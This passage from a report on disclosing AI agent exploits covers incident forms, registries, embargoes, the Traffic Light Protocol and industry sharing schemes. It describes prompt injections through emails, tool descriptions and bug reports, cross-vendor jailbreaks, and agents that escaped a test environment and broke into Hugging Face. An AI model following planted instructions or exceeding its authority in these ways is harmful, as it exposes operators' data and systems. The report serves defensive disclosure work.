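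The download comes in JSON, a format that gives every piece of information a machine-readable label, or in JSON-LD, an extended version that adds links identifying what each label refers to. For example, the entry for an affected model can link to its developer's page about that model, which makes it clear when two databases refer to the same one. In the paper's example, a report on an attack that extracted part of an OpenAI model, the labelled fields include severity, the access an attacker needs and a plan to publish within 30 days. The designers also provide for converting reports into the formats that CERT and several registries use.

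At the demo stage, reports go directly only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For everyone else, the last step produces a file and a list of names, and the reporter has to send the file. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found.

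The form also has gaps when used for agents. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that pass down the supply chain for future work, though shared packages and tools are the best-documented route by which agent exploits reach many operators. None of the 29 kinds of information in their comparison covers an agent's memory, chain of delegation or individual tool calls. A reporter can describe these in free text or attach a log, but software cannot easily sort or match information in those formats.

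### The registries

A registry gives each flaw or incident an identifier, so that people in different companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Six of them might take an agent exploit:

| Registry | What it accepts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | Security vulnerabilities in products | Anyone |
| AVID (AI Vulnerability Database) | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any AI system, including ethical and performance problems | Anyone |
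| AI Incident Database | Incidents, mostly from news coverage, and also hazards and vulnerabilities | Anyone |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI incidents, chiefly attacks | Anyone can read its catalogue of attack techniques, but the incident form offers no route to publication |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents and hazards found in news coverage | Anyone |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any AI system, for a bounty, and some incidents | The affected supplier at first, then possibly the public |

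Some of this may be out of date, because Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms for AVID, ATLAS and 0DIN in July and August 2025. At that time, the OECD had a reporting framework but no public submission form, though the Netherlands and some other countries were using the framework internally. The other evidence is more recent. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the Cline case of February 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues used the OECD monitor's data in June, and new CVE rules took effect on 25 August.

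Operators checking whether their own agents are at risk will get the most from CVE, because a CVE record names the affected product and versions. The incident databases are better suited to studying trends. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, and that their broad categories can group cases with different causes. Two leaks of customer data may look identical in such a database even if one agent read a planted email and the other loaded a poisoned tool, and the two operators would need different fixes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also cautions that collecting incidents does not reduce risk by itself, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage.

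### When an agent flaw gets a CVE number

Most organisations that assign CVE numbers are suppliers numbering flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, a condition with no security impact should not get a number, and others should accept a supplier's decision that its product has a vulnerability. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes two further conditions from an earlier version: the flaw must be public or about to be, and it must fall within the scope of the organisation assigning the number.

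EchoLeak, numbered CVE-2025-32711, met these tests easily. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The flaw gave outsiders a way to access data in an identifiable product, and Microsoft fixed it after the researchers reported it.

The number made EchoLeak easy to refer to, but the public advisories do not explain why the attack worked. Ezell and colleagues note that Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or may have recognised it as suspect and complied anyway. Without logs and details of Copilot's filters, outsiders cannot tell which happened or judge how well the repair works. A company running a different email agent learns from the record that such attacks are possible, but not whether its own agent has the same weakness.

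Purely behavioural flaws usually fail the test of security impact. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. That could harm users, but it gave attackers no access, so it belongs in a registry such as AVID or the AI Incident Database. Another rule excludes most ways of bypassing defences widely known to be imperfect. A new wording that gets past a prompt-injection filter would probably not receive a number, even if it worked on every agent using that filter.

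Whether unsafe settings should get a number is a matter of judgement. The rules favour numbering insecure defaults, which seems to cover the default configurations that Meged attacked. They advise against numbering a well-documented change made by an authorised user, and Cline's unsafe settings for Anthropic's component look more like such a change. Prompt injection is also hard to classify. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces its entry from the standard catalogue of weakness types, but the guidance there suggests that indirect injections and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its rules, may belong under other types.

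A legitimate product that someone has tampered with may get a CVE number, but a program that was malicious from the start must not, which appears to rule out most of the bad skills on ClawHub. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) criticizes CVE for leaving out backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The company sells security products and wants the scheme widened. The rule on tampered products leaves more room than its criticism suggests, at least for a model that was sound before someone altered it.

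A working group of the CVE Program has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group found that most issues arise in the applications built on models, not in the models. If a supplier outside the program will not request a number or cannot be reached, MITRE accepts a request from the person who found the flaw, provided the claim is new and valid.

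Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic recently received temporary authority to assign CVE numbers, but only for vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents first escaped from their test environment through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Willison (2026) points to release notes listing eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI. Those numbers identify flaws in Artifactory but do not describe what the agents did with the access.

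### An invented example

Suppose that a company called Larkfield publishes an MCP server that lets agents manage calendars. On 3 March somebody uses stolen credentials to release version 4.2.1, in which the description of one tool contains a hidden instruction. Agents read such descriptions to learn what each tool is for. An operator, a logistics firm, sees its agent sharing a calendar with a contact nobody recognises. By the next morning it has reproduced the problem, and Larkfield has confirmed it. A short alert could read:

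> Larkfield Calendar 4.2.1 makes AI agents leak calendar entries. The supplier confirmed this on 4 March at 11:00 UTC. The exploit works on at least two agent products and may affect others. Operators should remove version 4.2.1 and return to 4.2.0. They should also delete the contact "Larkfield Sync" from their agents' memory and search their logs for that name from 3 March onwards. The next update is due on 5 March at 11:00 UTC.

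The alert leaves out the hidden instruction, which operators do not need and attackers could copy. The full record takes longer to write and has different readers for different parts:

| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and status | Security incident, confirmed by the supplier | Public |
| Versions | Server 4.2.1 affected, 4.2.0 clean; exact versions of the agent and its model | Public |
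| Trajectory | Employee asks for a meeting; agent loads the tool descriptions, books the meeting, then shares 212 calendar entries | Summary public, full messages for investigators |
| Tool calls | One expected call to book the meeting, one unrequested call to share the calendar | Summary public |
| Memory | Agent saved "Larkfield Sync" as a trusted contact and used it in three later sessions | Public |
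| Permissions | Agent used the employee's account and could share calendars without approval | Public, without the name |
| Delegation | A scheduling agent passed the task to the calendar agent | Investigators |
| Outside content | Full copy of the tool description, and a hash, a code that identifies the file | Copy for the supplier and investigators, hash public |
| Transfer tests | Original agent, 14 of 20 runs; second product with the same model, 11 of 20; original product with another model, 0 of 20 | Public |

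The entry on memory changes the advice because the agent had already saved the contact. Removing the bad version would not have stopped the agent from sharing calendars with that contact. The 20 runs in the last test are too few to show that the other model is not vulnerable.

On FLARE-AI's form, the operator would answer yes to the questions on harm and bad intent. Larkfield's server was a legitimate product before the attacker altered it, so it could get a CVE number, though the rules do not require one. AVID and the AI Incident Database could also take the case. Those entries should include the CVE number, or readers may think they describe separate attacks.

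### Leaks, false reports, duplicates and attacks on the registry

The logs that make a report useful are full of private material. Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens among the things to document, but a token that still works would let any reader of the report into the system. The operator should revoke it first and report only which account it belonged to. For personal data, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with fixed categories that are each broad enough to contain many reports. A narrow category such as "hospital, calendar agent, March" might identify the victim without naming it.

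An attacker might also break into a company because it has a duty to report, hoping the report will expose the company's secrets. Publishing only totals would reduce that risk, but somebody who filed many fake reports could subtract them from the totals and work out what a competitor had reported.

False reports can do harm even when they are honest mistakes. A mistaken alert about Larkfield would make operators remove a working tool, and after several such mistakes they might ignore a true alert. Anonymous reports make this worse because staff cannot ask the reporter questions, but requiring names discourages people who fear retaliation. Some mistakes come from asking reporters for things they cannot know. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that an outsider could tell whether a model's training or its instructions had caused a flaw. Giving each entry a status, such as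 "unconfirmed" or "reproduced by a second party", would let a registry publish early without claiming too much.

Duplicates will be common, since one exploit can produce many slightly different prompts and outputs. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that matching exact text would miss these, and suggested matching by meaning. Under the CVE rules, problems that can be fixed independently count separately, while conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination count as one. This test works for software but is harder to apply when there is no patch. A registry should merge duplicates but keep a record of each report, because ten operators reporting the same exploit in one afternoon may be the first sign that it is spreading.

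The registry is also a target, because a store of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. This is one reason FLARE-AI keeps no copies. Attackers can also study the required fields and design an exploit that leaves no trace in any of them. If a registry uses agents to sort incoming reports, a report can carry a prompt injection, as the bug report at Cline did. Operators whose agents read the registry's entries face the same danger, so the exploit text should be kept in a restricted file that no agent opens by default. If operators block whatever the registry lists, an attacker who added one false entry could make them all shut off a legitimate package at the same time.

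## Coordinating disclosure among many developers and operators

If the invented Larkfield exploit had relied on a weakness in several companies' agents, withdrawing one bad release would not have stopped it. The logistics firm would have had to decide which other suppliers to tell, how long to let them work on a fix in private, and what to say in public.

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the affected suppliers privately and publishes it after an agreed period. During this period, called an embargo, everyone who knows about the vulnerability agrees to keep it secret. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) cites a survey of about 400 security researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything immediately. The other main source of advice is *The CERT Guide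 to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) from CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that DARPA set up after the Morris worm.

### From one report to a joint release

Coordination starts with finding out who else has the flaw. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes between vertical and horizontal supply chains. In a vertical chain, many products contain the same faulty component, so one supplier writes the fix and the others add it to their products. Microsoft's Azure DevOps server is a vertical case, because fixing the server protects the users of every agent that connects to it. In a horizontal chain, many suppliers have made the same mistake separately, and each needs its own fix. An injection that works on several companies' models is a horizontal case. CERT/CC calls horizontal cases rare in ordinary software, but they may be common among agents, since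 all language models are prone to prompt injection.

A horizontal case can become very large when developers copy mistakes. CERT/CC once found faulty encrypted connections in more than 23,000 Android apps and had to deal with thousands of suppliers. The flaw was so common partly because developers had repeated the same errors. Other developers could also have copied the unsafe settings that Cline used with Anthropic's component.

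If nobody looks for other affected products, a flaw can go unfixed for years. FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass requests to other programs. Somebody found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it several times, but nobody investigated its effect on related products until a working exploit was found in real use in 2016. It then received 14 CVE numbers.

A finder dealing with more than a few suppliers usually needs a coordinator. If all the parties talk to each other directly, ten parties form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225. CERT/CC traditionally avoided this by speaking to each supplier separately, and a shared channel is now the alternative. A coordinator can also pass on a report without revealing who made it. FIRST advises multiple coordinators to choose one as the lead, because confusion between coordinators has caused early publication.

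The coordinator then negotiates the embargo, with the parties agreeing on a publication date, whom each may tell, and what would end the embargo early. Suppliers rarely finish at the same time, and one that is ready first will want to protect its own customers immediately, which exposes everyone else's. According to CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization*, there is no single right answer to this. It recommends reminding suppliers that they will work together on future cases, since one that repeatedly publishes early probably won't be told about the next one.

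During the embargo, suppliers write repairs and security firms prepare ways to detect the exploit. FIRST encourages suppliers to offer workarounds even if these make a product less useful. For an agent, a workaround might be to turn off one tool or require a person's approval before the agent sends anything. The coordinator circulates a draft advisory so the suppliers can correct it.

On the agreed day, everyone publishes under a common identifier. The advisory has to mention the flaw, because operators put off updates that don't seem urgent. In June 2015 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed a flaw without recognising it as a security problem, and they labelled it as one only in May 2016. Suppliers that had taken the whole 2015 update were protected from it eleven months before those that installed only labelled security fixes. An operator that stays on an older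 version of a model could miss an unannounced repair in the same way.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

People who receive a confidential report need to know whom they may tell. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* answers this with four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

| Label | Who may have the information | A possible use for an agent exploit |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | Working exploit text shown to engineers in a meeting |
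| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A supplier's unfinished repair |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and among its clients who need to know | Workarounds sent out before publication |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Indicators for other security teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public advisory |

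Documents from before TLP 2.0, including FIRST's 2020 guidelines, use TLP:WHITE for information that anyone may share. The sender chooses the label and can add restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the sender first. The labels depend on trust and are not enforced technically, so an email agent that copies a TLP:RED message into a shared summary would break the rule even if no one intended it.

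TLP:AMBER lets an organisation share information with its clients, but a business that only buys access to an AI developer's model may not qualify as a client. The protocol defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. A coordinator that wants a developer to pass a warning to its customers should therefore give explicit permission.

### Whom to tell first

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* recommends first telling the suppliers that can write the fix, because everyone else usually has to wait for it. Operators are told later, as are companies that build on the suppliers' products. Operators may be told earlier if they can protect themselves before a fix exists, as they can with many agent exploits. A company can cut off its agent's email access in minutes, while a developer might need weeks to make a model less likely to follow text planted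 by an attacker. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, says in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* that protecting customers may often mean contacting a product's users before the public.

Telling only some operators raises a question of fairness, because those left out remain exposed while their competitors are safe. CERT/CC usually tells those who can contribute to the solution and have earned its trust. It may also tell operators of critical national infrastructure if it thinks they are at risk. It sometimes leaves out a supplier it does not trust to keep the embargo, though this leaves that supplier's customers exposed.

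Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each of n parties has the same independent probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With CERT/CC's illustrative p of one in 1,000, that chance is about 1% for ten parties, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 suppliers about Log4j, a widely used logging component, and believes it missed some. At the same p, the chance of a leak among that many parties is about 81%.

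In this model, halving the embargo reduces the risk of a leak as much as halving the number of parties told, and it leaves nobody out. If each party has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking per week, 100 parties have a 10% chance of a leak in the first week and a 45% chance over six weeks. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* accordingly suggests shorter embargoes for larger cases, but larger cases also tend to take longer to repair.

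### How long to wait

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that, by default, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if fixing it requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large company to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* is less definite, answering "It depends" to the question of whether 45 days, 90 days or three years is right.

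The researcher who reported the Cline flaw waited 39 days before publishing. CERT/CC would have counted Cline as unresponsive a little later, six weeks after its last reply. If he had waited the full 45 days in CERT/CC's disclosure policy, he would have published on 15 February, two days before somebody used the stolen credential.

Suppliers have reasons to ask for more time before disclosure, and economists have studied whether they should get it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets the protected period and a supplier that then decides when to release a patch. The supplier usually takes longer than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm. The public body can correct this by shortening the period. A longer period does not always produce a better patch. The possibility of workarounds favours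 a shorter period, but workarounds can also increase total harm because users who cannot apply them may end up worse off. The model shows which way to adjust a deadline but does not give a standard number of days.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to examine how suppliers responded to disclosure. They found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the increase at 137% and estimated that immediate disclosure brought a patch almost 29 days sooner. If the daily chance of a patch stayed constant, a 137% increase would cut an average wait of 50 days to about 21. Suppliers also responded more slowly when CERT/CC was not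 handling the flaw, which suggests that a coordinator speeds up repairs.

The Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, used the same data to plot how long the flaws went unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. A simple plot can mislead, though, if the flaws that became public were less serious than those kept private, since suppliers fix serious flaws faster. The data are also from the early 2000s, when most customers had to install patches themselves.

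Cline is only one case, but it fits the theory, because the company acted on the day the researcher published. Pressure is less effective when a supplier has no working fix, as with the Copilot worm in Word documents.

Companies that discover their own agents have caused harm often wait longer to disclose it than CERT/CC would. According to IT Brew, the security firm Manifold examined 59 public cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. By then, even an exploit that doubled its number of compromised agents once a day could have reached nearly every vulnerable agent.

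### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017, researchers at Google told Intel, AMD and Arm about design flaws in most modern processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that let one program read another's data. Dozens of companies eventually had to write fixes. They agreed to publish on 9 January 2018 but published on 3 January because outsiders had worked out many of the details.

Much of the information came from the repair work, because programmers develop Linux in public and some of them noticed an unusually large and urgent change to the way it handles memory. On 2 January, The Register reported a serious processor flaw. Agent developers could have the same problem, since many agents and MCP servers are open source and anyone can read a proposed repair. FIRST warns that one supplier's published fix can reveal the same flaw in other suppliers' products.

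Another failure was that Intel did not give government response teams early notice of the flaw, on the grounds that they could not help repair it. CERT/CC now cites the case as an example of how late notice leads to wrong or inadequate advice. Its own first advisory said that fully removing the flaw required replacing the processor, but it soon recommended installing updates instead. Even without helping with the repair, the response teams could have used earlier notice to prepare better instructions for the people running the machines.

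The hub arrangement was also under strain. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018) quotes a letter to the US Congress in which Microsoft describes separate conversations with each supplier as suitable for simpler cases than this one. An agent exploit that involved a model, an agent product and a tool from three different companies would be hard to repair if their engineers could not speak to each other.

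### How much to publish

Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw at once, including a working exploit. Its supporters assume that attackers may already know about the flaw, so operators should know too. Operators can also use the exploit to test their systems. However, suppliers have no time to prepare. In November 2015, a blog post published working exploits for several products that used Apache Commons Collections, a common programming library. Nobody had warned the suppliers directly, although a conference paper had described the underlying problem ten months earlier.

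Delayed disclosure gives suppliers time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, provided nobody else finds or leaks it. Partial disclosure is a compromise in which the finder or supplier announces the affected product, the worst possible impact and the date of the full advisory. On 28 April 2016, for example, OpenSSL's maintainers announced that they would fix several serious flaws on 3 May, which gave companies five days to get staff ready.

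FIRST recommends considering advance notices of a flaw, but CERT/CC's advice is "Don't tease." In CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who knows which feature has a flaw can often find the flaw. Both pieces of advice can be followed if the notice names the product but not the feature, and comes only a few days before the repair. CERT/CC's warning matters more for agents, because somebody who hears that an email agent follows hidden instructions can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon without writing any code.

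Once attackers are using an exploit, CERT/CC considers the embargo over and wants everyone to publish whatever advice they have, even if a supplier can only confirm that it is working on the problem. Further delay would protect operators from attackers who have not yet heard of the exploit, but leave them without advice on defending against those who have. Full disclosure, however, could equip many more attackers, because anybody can copy a planted instruction and paste it into a web page, whereas a published software exploit often takes some skill to adapt.

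Publishing a warning reduces the number of successful attacks if (1 − c) × m is less than 1, where c is the share of exposed operators who protect themselves after publication and m is the factor by which publication multiplies attacks on those still exposed. Suppose 70% of operators act on the warning. If the full text leads copycats to attack the rest five times as often, successful attacks rise by half. If a partial warning only doubles the attacks on them, successful attacks fall by 40%. Nobody has measured these values for agent exploits, and 70% is probably too high, given how few system owners had installed the available fixes before the Code Red and Slammer worms spread.

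Research on ordinary software also suggests that publishing a flaw can help either attackers or defenders. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study in which, for about nine of 15 months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them, while defenders were ahead in the other six.

When attackers are already using an exploit, it is usually best to publish the affected products, the workaround and any indicators immediately, but withhold the working exploit text. Suppliers and the people verifying repairs still need that text and can receive it under TLP:RED or TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Withholding it will not stop an attacker who finds a copy on a live web page. Most operators will also be unable to test whether the workaround protects them, so somebody with access to the text should test it on the main agent products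 and publish the results.

### Jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models

Developers have already warned each other about jailbreaks. In April 2024, Anthropic published research on many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very long prompts to overcome a model's refusals, after briefing other developers in confidence. In June 2024, Microsoft described Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that had worked on models from several companies, and said it had shared its findings with other providers. In both cases, the company that found the problem decided whom to tell.

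CERT/CC handled such a case in 2025. In January it had published a note about a jailbreak of a single product, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). In April it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211. Two people had each reported a method that got past the safety rules of many companies' models, using almost identical wording for each model. One method worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven of them.

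According to the note, CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the note on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond, close to CERT/CC's standard period, but X had only 17. The note names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft.

The suppliers' responses were less orderly. According to the note, various suppliers had provided statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first method, but also names it among the services on which that method worked. It lists the other six suppliers as "unknown". Readers therefore cannot tell from the note which services were safe by the time it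 was published.

Even so, this case was easier than most agent exploits would be. The suppliers ran the models on their own machines and could change them for every customer at once, so CERT/CC did not have to find any operators. It also rated the jailbreaks, taken by themselves, as low severity.

In early 2025, Pillar Security told the makers of Cursor and GitHub Copilot that hidden text in shared configuration files could make their coding agents write unsafe code. Both replied that users were responsible for checking what the agents produced, and Pillar published its findings in March. CERT/CC's guidance allows this, because a reporter has no obligation to wait once a supplier declines to act. The warning then has to reach operators, since only they can still reduce the risk.

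### Reaching operators nobody knows

Finding the right people is the hardest part of warning on a large scale. In a 2016 study that CERT/CC draws on, Ben Stock, Giancarlo Pellegrino and Christian Rossow examined attempts to tell website owners about flaws in their sites. They concluded that such campaigns would have little effect until someone solved the problem of finding contacts. CERT/CC has also handled AI flaws with no obvious supplier to contact. One of its notes concerned a weakness in every image or text classifier trained by a very common mathematical method, and CERT/CC could not say who should fix it or even which products had it.

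A coordinator can reach operators through companies that already have a connection to them. Developers that sell access to a model can send a warning to their account holders and ask them to forward it to their own customers. These developers can also block a known exploit text for everyone who uses the hosted model, but they cannot block it in copies that operators run on their own machines.

Cloud hosts have a billing contact for each customer. Where they manage the software, they can look for a bad package version and remove it. Otherwise they may have no right to check, and the billing contact may not pass a security warning to the right person.

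Registries of tools, skills and packages can withdraw a bad item and warn anyone who tries to install it. Some also have accounts or download records that let them contact earlier users. Registries are especially useful for MCP servers, many of which have no identifiable owner.

The maintainers of a protocol such as MCP can reach the programmers who build agents and tools with it, and can change an unsafe default, but only slowly. CERT/CC still considers a group of 2002 flaws in a network management standard one of its most complex cases, because almost every product that followed the standard needed a fix.

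Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposes a disclosure centre that would send each report along such routes, including to model hubs, hosting services and app developers, and to the public after a delay. FLARE-AI also suggests recipients, but leaves most of the sending to the reporter. Either system would work faster with contacts collected in advance. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to prepare, before they need it, a list of organisations that should get early notice.

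Relays make secrecy harder, since a developer that writes to 50,000 customers cannot expect all of them to keep the exploit secret. A coordinator should therefore give early notice only to the few relays that can block the exploit centrally, and ask the rest to send their messages on the day of publication. A public advisory is still necessary in every case, because it can reach operators who are on nobody's contact list and prompts suppliers the coordinator missed to come forward.

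### Choosing a course of action

Most of these decisions depend on whether attackers are using the exploit and whether a supplier can fix it with an update or by changing a hosted service. Many operators keep too few logs to notice an attack, so "not exploited" means only that nobody has found evidence yet. If evidence appears, the coordinator should switch to the corresponding row for an exploit in use without waiting for the embargo to end.

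| Situation | Tell first | Wait | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exploited, fixable | The supplier that can write the repair, then suppliers that build on its product | Up to 45 days by default, less if many parties know | The repair and affected versions on one day, with the working text held back until most operators have updated |
| Not exploited, not fixable | A coordinator, and the developers, hosts and registries that can block the exploit or change a default | Only as long as it takes to test workarounds | Who is exposed and which settings to change, without the working text |
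| Exploited, fixable | Suppliers, relays and operators at the same time | No embargo | A workaround and indicators now, the repair when it is ready, and the working text after most operators have updated |
| Exploited, not fixable | Relays that can block the exploit, and operators at the same time | No embargo | What to switch off and which indicators to block, with the working text restricted to those testing defences for as long as it still works |

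## Organisations and proposals for sharing agent incidents since 2024

CERT/CC could coordinate the response to the 2025 jailbreaks because the people who found them knew where to report them. An operator whose agent has leaked a client's data has no equally obvious place to report it. Since 2024, companies and US government agencies have set up or proposed several schemes that might take such a report. Some have not been put into practice, and most share what they learn only with a limited membership. To help against a spreading exploit, a scheme also has to warn operators that run the same software and have not yet noticed a problem.

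### MITRE's exchange and the CISA playbook

MITRE, the research organisation whose 53-field form Longpre and colleagues examined, launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can report an attack on an AI system in use, or an accident involving one. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with the scheme's members. At the launch, it said it would consider membership for organisations that submitted incidents.

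This gives companies a reason to report. But an operator that has had no incident has nothing to submit, and may be the one a warning would help most. Reporting is voluntary and has no deadline. Outsiders can read MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, but they can't learn from a general description that one version of a tool turned malicious this morning.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook is a guide to sharing information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme in which agencies and companies respond to threats together. About 150 specialists contributed to it, partly through two exercises in 2024 that simulated AI security incidents. A company reporting an incident uses a checklist to describe what it observed, which system the attack hit and how it detected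 the problem. Sharing is voluntary, and the company can use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees its report. CISA can compare the report with others and warn its partners or the public.

As designed, the playbook is closer to the original CERT model than the other new schemes are, because CISA already publishes advisories that anyone can read. But it works only if CISA has the staff and standing to act on the reports. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reports that the agency is not part of the administration's new group on AI. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

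### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Flaws include jailbreaks and other weaknesses that could undermine a model's safety or security. Threats include attempts to break into or manipulate a model.

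When Anthropic and Microsoft found jailbreaks in 2024, each decided for itself which other developers to tell. The agreement gives members a permanent channel for such warnings, but each member still chooses what to share and when. The announcement set no deadlines, and outsiders cannot easily judge how often members use the channel because the exchanges are confidential.

Only operators that also develop frontier models can join, but others can still benefit. If several large developers blocked an exploit text on their hosted models on the same day, they could protect many agents without warning any operators.

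Some exploits would probably never reach the Forum. It focuses on severe risks to public safety and national security, so members may not think a leaked calendar is worth reporting. If the fault lies in another company's tool, the model developer may not hear about it, or may consider it someone else's responsibility, as the makers of Cursor and GitHub Copilot did with Pillar Security's findings.

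### The AI-ISAC

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. It assigned the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, to set up the center with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The center was still under discussion in February 2026.

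The plan did not settle who could join, what they would report or how quickly. The proposed center might work like existing ISACs, where a member reports an attack to the center's analysts, who remove the member's name and send an alert to the other members. A bank can therefore learn, perhaps within hours, of an attack on a competitor before it suffers the same attack. Operators have no promise of a comparable warning from MITRE's exchange or under the Forum's agreement.

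Most existing ISACs serve one sector, which suits threats aimed at a particular kind of business. An agent exploit is more likely to spread among companies that use the same software, and a bank, a hospital and a retailer may all run the same agent. An AI-ISAC could admit companies from every sector, or it could send alerts to the existing ISACs to forward to their members. The second option would save the new center from building thousands of contacts, but would add a step to each warning. Neither option would automatically include small businesses or operators abroad.

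### What SAFE members would report

The most detailed proposal came from industry. In late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. On 4 August the alliance published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes how SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

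The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could attend as observers without control. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report an incident if an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
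- breaches confidential information; or
- continues to probe a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count as unauthorised access. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a security evaluation at the time, but under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An operator that believed its agents were working in a simulation would still have to report what they did to a real system.

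These criteria concern an agent's actions, which may not show how dangerous an exploit is to other operators. Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent delete its own operator's files. The agent has not touched anyone else's system or exposed anything confidential, so the operator might have no duty to report an incident, even though another company's agent could read the same instruction an hour later. The tampered Cline release also fits the criteria poorly, because ordinary installation code, rather than an AI system exceeding its authority, put the unwanted agent on people's machines. Cline would have had a clearer duty to report the theft of its credentials, if it knew that its bug-report agent had exposed them.

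The rule on probing depends on the operator suspecting something. An operator that seldom checks its logs will suspect less and so have fewer events to report, even if its agents behave worse than a competitor's. A count of SAFE reports would partly measure how carefully members monitor their agents.

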